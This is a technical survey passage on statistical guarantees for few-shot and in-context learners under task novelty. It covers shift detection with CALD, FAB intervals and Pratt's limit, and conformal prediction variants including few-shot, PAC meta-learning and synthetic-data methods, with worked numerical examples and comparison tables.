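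### Why harmless shifts cause false alarms

A shift in the inputs reduces accuracy only if it moves more cases into the region where the model makes mistakes. Suppose a hospital model is reliable for patients under 70 and unreliable above that age. A new clinic with more 30-year-olds and fewer 50-year-olds has clearly different patients, but the model's accuracy is unchanged. Without labels, a detector that compares the two populations can't show that the difference is harmless.

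Nguyen and colleagues prove a version of this for CALD and regard some false alarms as unavoidable. On hospital readmissions for diabetes, accuracy rose by 2.3 points after the shift, yet CALD raised an alarm at least 92% of the time with either model. On bank marketing data, it raised an alarm at least 98% of the time. Accuracy there fell by 4.4 points, slightly too little to count as harmful, though many users would want to know about a drop that large.

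An alternative to detecting shift is to train for it. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, from 2024, learns from simulated datasets whose rules change over time. It lowered accuracy after the shift by 1.4 points on average across the 14 datasets, and by 2.2 points on the half where the shift was harmful. Every shift in that half remained harmful. The test was hard for a model designed for gradual drift, since many of the datasets involve other changes, such as from photographs to drawings. Still, the results suggest that simulating one kind of shift gives little protection against others.

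### Which novelty each method can detect

| Method | Data needed from deployment | Reference needed | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior predictive check | Measurements from the new task | A prior with known predictions | Tasks with improbable data | Foreign tasks with ordinary data |
| LUMA | A few labelled examples | A learned prior with a computable likelihood | Unfamiliar functions | Functions close to familiar ones |
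| Bound violation | Costs from a batch of new environments | A bound on training cost | Any change that clearly raises the average cost | Small increases, and failures on a few tasks within a good average |
| CALD | A batch of unlabelled rows (128 in the tests) | Labelled rows from the same task | Changes in the inputs | Changed rules, and tasks unfamiliar from the start |

The problems CALD cannot detect matter most for novel tasks. If a disease starts to cause different symptoms but the patients' recorded features look the same, only labels can reveal the change. And if a whole table follows a rule that the PFN's prior excludes, CALD finds no difference between the anchor and the new batch because both follow that rule.

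### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to drop the prior. In the running example, the learner would report z/2 ± 1.39 when there is no alarm and z ± 1.96 when there is one.

| True mean | Chance of an alarm | Coverage, prior always used | Coverage, prior dropped after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 78% | 75% |
| 3 | 59% | 41% | 57% |
| 4 | 89% | 11% | 87% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 95% |

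Dropping the prior after an alarm works well for tasks far from the prior's centre, and if the prior is right, average coverage falls only from 95% to about 94%. But at a mean of 3, coverage is still only 57%, because the method cannot correct cases that raise no alarm. At a mean of 2, dropping the prior makes coverage slightly worse. An alarm requires a measurement above 2.77, which is already too high, and the prior would have pulled the estimate back towards the truth. A robust mixture prior replaces this abrupt switch with a gradual one, but has the same difficulty with moderately unusual tasks.

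## Which methods keep a guarantee on a new task, and what do they need?

Some methods guarantee 95% coverage for one particular unusual task, but they need either a correct noise model or a fair number of labelled examples from that task. Methods that need less have to assume that the new task resembles earlier ones. Robust empirical Bayes intervals and robust mixture priors limit the damage from a wrong prior, and shift detectors sometimes give a warning, but none of them provides this guarantee.

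### Using the prior only to shorten the interval

One way to build a 95% confidence interval is to test every possible value of μ and include the values that the test doesn't reject. If each test rejects a true value 5% of the time, the interval contains the true mean 95% of the time, whatever that mean is. In the running example, the interval z ± 1.96 comes from tests that split the 5% equally between measurements too high for μ and measurements too low.

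In 1963 Pratt used a prior to choose how to split a test's 5% error rate between low and high measurements. For each μ, his test rejects as often as possible when the measurement follows the prior's predictions, N(0, 2). Most of those measurements lie well below 3, so the test of μ = 3 uses nearly all of its 5% on low measurements. It rejects 3 when z is below 1.36, compared with a lower cutoff of 1.04 for the standard test. The error rate for a true value stays at 5% even if the prior is wrong. Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, extended the method to groups with unknown variances and called it "frequentist, assisted by Bayes" (FAB).

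| Measurement | No prior | FAB interval | Posterior interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.96 to 1.96 | −1.64 to 1.64 | −1.39 to 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.04 to 3.96 | 0.02 to 3.64 | −0.39 to 2.39 |
| 5 | 3.04 to 6.96 | 1.12 to 6.64 | 1.11 to 3.89 |
| 20 | 18.04 to 21.96 | 6.12 to 21.64 | 8.61 to 11.39 |

If the prior is right, FAB intervals are on average about 12% shorter than intervals that ignore the prior, and posterior intervals are about 29% shorter. For a task with mean μ = 5, FAB intervals are on average about 41% longer than intervals that ignore the prior, but they still contain the mean 95% of the time, while posterior intervals contain it 1% of the time. FAB intervals keep their 95% coverage even if the prior excludes means above 3, because the method tests those values too.

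The FAB interval gets longer without limit as the measurement moves away from zero, a drawback shown in the last row of the table. A 1998 modification, reviewed in *Direction Preferring Confidence Intervals* (2024), caps the length. *Bayes-assisted Confidence Regions* (Cortinovis, 2024) gets a similar result with heavy-tailed priors, which make the interval return to the standard one when the measurement is extreme. Heavy tails bring the same benefit to posterior intervals, but FAB intervals keep their coverage even without heavy tails.

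### Pratt's limit

Pratt's limit of about 15% applies when the variance is known. His argument is short enough to give in full.

1. The expected length of an interval is the probability that it includes a value m, added up (integrated) over all values of m.
2. Suppose the true mean is 0. To make the interval as short as possible, the test of each positive m should reject as often as possible when the mean is 0. The best test rejects m when z is below m − 1.645, so the interval includes m with probability Φ(1.645 − m).
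3. Adding this up over all positive m gives 1.645 × 0.95 + 0.103, or 1.67. Negative values contribute the same amount, for a total of 3.33.

The shortest possible interval is 85% as long as the standard one, which has a length of 3.92 (*Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (2015) gives 84.99%). Even someone who guessed the true mean exactly could not get a shorter interval.

### The radon data

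Hoff's radon results appear to violate the limit. The FAB interval was shorter than the standard one in 77 of the 82 counties, and the standard intervals were 30% wider on average.

This is because Pratt's limit assumes a known variance, while here each county's variance has to be estimated, often from a handful of homes. The standard interval therefore uses a multiplier from the t-distribution, which is large for small samples. Moving the whole 5% to one side reduces that multiplier by much more than it reduces 1.96, the multiplier for a known variance.

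| Homes measured | Standard multiplier | Smallest FAB multiplier | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 6.31 | 50% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.92 | 32% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.13 | 23% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 1.73 | 17% |
| Variance known | 1.96 | 1.64 | 16% |

This fits the pattern Yu and Hoff report. The gains were largest in counties with few homes and radon levels near the average. The five counties where the FAB interval was longer had moderate or large samples and means some distance from the average.

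Yu and Hoff also ran 10,000 simulations in which they treated the observed county means and variances as the true ones. The average widths were 2.28 for standard intervals, 1.60 for FAB intervals and 1.61 for empirical Bayes intervals. The empirical Bayes intervals had coverage between about 91% and 98% depending on the county, while the FAB intervals kept the guarantee for every county without being wider on average. This won't be true in general. In the running example, where the variance is known, keeping the guarantee means losing more than half of the reduction in length.

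The method requires the analyst to estimate the prior for a county from the other counties only, because otherwise the tests depend on the data they are testing. It also requires the measurements within a county to be normally distributed. Conformal prediction doesn't need a noise model, which is useful for data such as hospital patients or the rows of a table, where a trusted noise model is rarely available.

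### Conformal prediction on the task's own examples

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. The most common version is split conformal prediction.

1. Fix a model and a score that measures how badly a candidate answer fits its prediction, such as the size of the error.
2. Compute the score for m labelled examples of the new task that the model has not learned from.
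3. For coverage of 1 − α, find the score with rank (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new input, include every answer whose score is no larger than that.

Suppose a model's errors on nine labelled examples are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6. For 80% coverage, the threshold is the eighth smallest error, 1.8, because 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8. If the model predicts 4 for a new case, the interval runs from 2.2 to 5.8. As long as the ten examples are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has an 80% chance of being one of the eight smallest.

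With nine labelled examples, the rank for 95% coverage would be 9.5, which rounds up to 10. This exceeds the number of examples, so the only set with guaranteed coverage includes every possible answer. The same happens with any number of labelled examples below 19, so a finite 95% interval needs at least 19, and few-shot learners often have fewer.

The guarantee holds for any learned prior, but a bad prior makes the intervals wide. Suppose the learner in the running example gets a first measurement of 5 from a task whose true mean μ is 5, and so predicts 2.5 for later ones. The largest error among 19 further measurements is typically about 4.3, which makes the 95% interval 2.5 ± 4.3. A model that had predicted 5 would have got about ±2.1. Both intervals are valid for the next measurement, but conformal prediction guarantees coverage only for observable outcomes, not for μ itself, which FAB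 intervals cover.

Holding back 19 examples seems wasteful when they could have corrected the prediction. Full conformal prediction uses every labelled example for both prediction and calibration, but it has to refit the model for each candidate answer. With an in-context learner, refitting takes only another pass through the network. *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds on this but leaves regression to future work.

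The 95% is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples. With exactly 19 examples, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9 to the power of 19) that coverage on later cases will be below 90%. Someone who wants to be 90% sure of at least 95% coverage needs 45 examples. The coverage rate is also an average over inputs, so the prediction sets can fail mostly on one kind of patient.

Within-task shift breaks the guarantee because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the labelled ones. If the errors are normally distributed but three times as large on the new cases, coverage falls from 95% to about 49%. A weighted version of the method restores the guarantee if the analyst knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and if the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed.

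### Borrowing calibration from other tasks

When the new task has too few labels, a method can instead learn from other tasks how large the errors usually are. *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) does this in three steps.

1. Use some earlier tasks to train two models. One scores candidate answers after seeing a few examples of a task. The other predicts, from the same few examples, the threshold that 95% of the right answers' scores will fall below.
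2. Apply both to a separate group of calibration tasks that have many labelled examples. Find the smallest correction to the threshold that brings average coverage to 95%, counting the unseen new task as if its coverage were zero.
3. On the new task, predict the threshold, add the correction, and include every answer that scores below it.

The proof applies the same ranking argument to tasks. If the tasks are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected coverage is at least the average from step 2. The minimum of 19 now applies to calibration tasks, because with fewer, counting one task's coverage as zero keeps the average below 95%.

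The table gives the average size of nominal 95% prediction sets. The baseline is full conformal prediction, which uses a meta-learned score and only the new task's examples. The classification tasks had ten classes with 16 examples each, and the sets had to be valid within each class.

| Tasks | New task's examples only | With calibration tasks |
|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet photographs | 10.00 | 3.80 |
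| Relations between entities in a sentence | 10.00 | 1.65 |
| Activity of chemical compounds | infinite | 3.44 |

The first column is uninformative because a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 examples and only 16 were available. At 90%, where 16 examples are enough, the gains were smaller, and the prediction sets for photographs shrank from 4.22 classes to 2.85. Coverage at the 95% level was 95% to 97%, as the theory predicts, but in each trial the researchers split one pool of test tasks into calibration tasks and a target task, which makes the tasks exchangeable by design.

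The guarantee holds only on average over tasks, which isn't very reassuring for a self-driving car in a new region or a hospital with a new group of patients. The method in *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) therefore controls three probabilities separately.

- ε is the error rate on new examples of a task.
- α is the share of new tasks, together with their few examples, on which the error rate may exceed ε.
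- δ is the chance that the calibration tasks were so unrepresentative that the share exceeds α.

One method finds, for each calibration task, a threshold that keeps the error rate below ε. It then picks a single threshold that keeps the error rate below ε on nearly all of those tasks and applies it unchanged to the new task. It uses the new task's few examples only to adapt the model, so it needs no further labels for calibration.

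The running example shows how the two guarantees differ. Suppose the analyst uses a very large number of earlier tasks from N(0, 1) with known means to set the width of an interval centred on z/2.

| Guarantee | Interval | Coverage at μ = 0 | μ = 1.64 | μ = 3 | μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on average over tasks | z/2 ± 1.16 | 98% | 75% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 90% for nine tasks in ten | z/2 ± 1.46 | 99.7% | 90% | 47% | 2% |
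| 90% for every task | z ± 1.64 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The second guarantee covers moderately unusual tasks, but it allows failure on one task in ten, and those will be the most unusual ones. Neither of the first two guarantees applies to a new task from a different population.

Park and colleagues tested their method with ε = α = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. On photographs, relations between entities, and heart-disease surveys, its error rate was below 10% in at least 90% of trials. The error rate of Fisch and colleagues' method exceeded 10% in more than 10% of trials, but that method is not guaranteed to meet this standard. Conformal-style sets calibrated on 20 labelled examples per class from the new task also met the standard but were larger than Park and colleagues' sets.

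The photograph test used 16 classes for calibration and 20 others for testing, so the tasks didn't strictly come from one distribution. The error rates still held up, which is encouraging. The 99.999% confidence is harder to accept, because with these settings the method needs at least 225 independent calibration tasks. The photograph test had 500, but they all drew on the same 16 classes. The heart-disease test had 250, each covering one US state in one year between 2015 and 2019, so the same states recur. Because 250 is so close to the minimum, the method also had to use the most cautious of the 250 thresholds.

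### Newer methods that borrow data

Recent work has taken two directions, depending on whether the new task has labelled data. When it does, the method in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) combines a few real examples with many borrowed ones, which can come from related tasks or an image generator. One test used 15 labelled photographs from 30 classes and 1,000 generated images. Ordinary conformal prediction at 95% returned all 30 classes every time, while the new method returned smaller sets.

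With these numbers, the threshold is either the largest of the 15 real scores or roughly the 95% point of the borrowed scores, whichever is higher. A new score falls below the largest of the 15 with probability at least 15/16, so coverage is at least 93.75% however misleading the borrowed data are. This guarantee is strong, but most of it comes from the 15 real examples. Using the largest real score alone as the threshold would also guarantee 93.75% coverage, without any borrowed data.

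Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, extend the idea to hypothesis tests and other procedures. Their method runs the same procedure three times, twice on the real data with target errors of, say, 5% and 7%, and once on the real and borrowed data together with a target of 5%. The final set contains everything in the 7% set, plus any answers that the other two sets share. Because it includes the 7% set, its error rate never exceeds 7%. They call the extra two percentage points an "admission cost" for the chance to benefit from borrowed data, and prove that some increase is necessary.

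*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) presents a method that needs no real data from the new task. In the main example, a language model imitates survey respondents, and the goal is to estimate the average rating that real respondents would give a political or social group. The method measures the gap between the real and simulated averages on earlier questions, then adds the range of those gaps to the simulated average for the new question. With 33 earlier questions and a target of 85%, the simplest version uses the second-smallest and second-largest gaps to set the ends of the interval. A finite 95% interval requires at least 39 earlier tasks because this method must allow for errors in both directions. Intervals that treated the simulated answers as real were far too narrow and missed the true averages, while the corrected intervals had about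 the intended coverage.

If the tasks aren't exchangeable, guaranteed coverage falls by a penalty based on how much the joint distribution of the gaps would change, in total variation distance, if the new task swapped places with an earlier one. Analysts can reduce the penalty by giving more weight to similar tasks, but they can't calculate it for a task that has no data.

In the running example, a model that uses only the prior would predict 0 for every task, so the gaps equal the task means. With many earlier tasks, the method gives the interval 0 ± 1.96, which excludes a mean of 5.

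When some real data are available, Tan and Zrnic suggest computing a second interval from those data alone and reporting where the two intervals overlap. With a 2.5% error rate for each interval, a measurement of 5 gives 2.76 to 7.24 from the data and −2.24 to 2.24 from the earlier tasks. These don't overlap, so the conflict is at least obvious. With a measurement of 4, they overlap between 1.76 and 2.24, which looks very precise but excludes the true mean of 5. Bashari and colleagues avoid this problem because their final set always contains a set based on real data alone.

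### What each method needs

The target in the table is 95% unless otherwise noted. An excluded task here is one that neither the learned prior nor the calibration tasks allow for.

| Method | What must be true | Labels from the new task | Rare task | Excluded task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB intervals | Normal measurements; prior estimated from other tasks only | 1 if the variance is known, otherwise 2 | Coverage holds, interval gets longer | Coverage holds if the noise model is right |
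| Conformal prediction | Labelled and new cases are exchangeable | At least 19 | Coverage holds, sets may be large | Same as for a rare task |
| Conformal prediction with borrowed data | Same as above | 15 in the main test | Coverage of at least 93.75% in that test | Same as for a rare task |
| Few-shot conformal prediction | Tasks are exchangeable; at least 19 calibration tasks | A few, to adapt the model | Can fail, with little effect on the average | No guarantee |
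| PAC prediction sets for meta-learning | Tasks are independent draws from one distribution; often hundreds of calibration tasks | A few, to adapt the model | Can be among the share α that fail | No guarantee |
| Intervals from simulated data | Tasks are exchangeable; at least 39 earlier tasks | None | Can fail, with little effect on the average | No guarantee |
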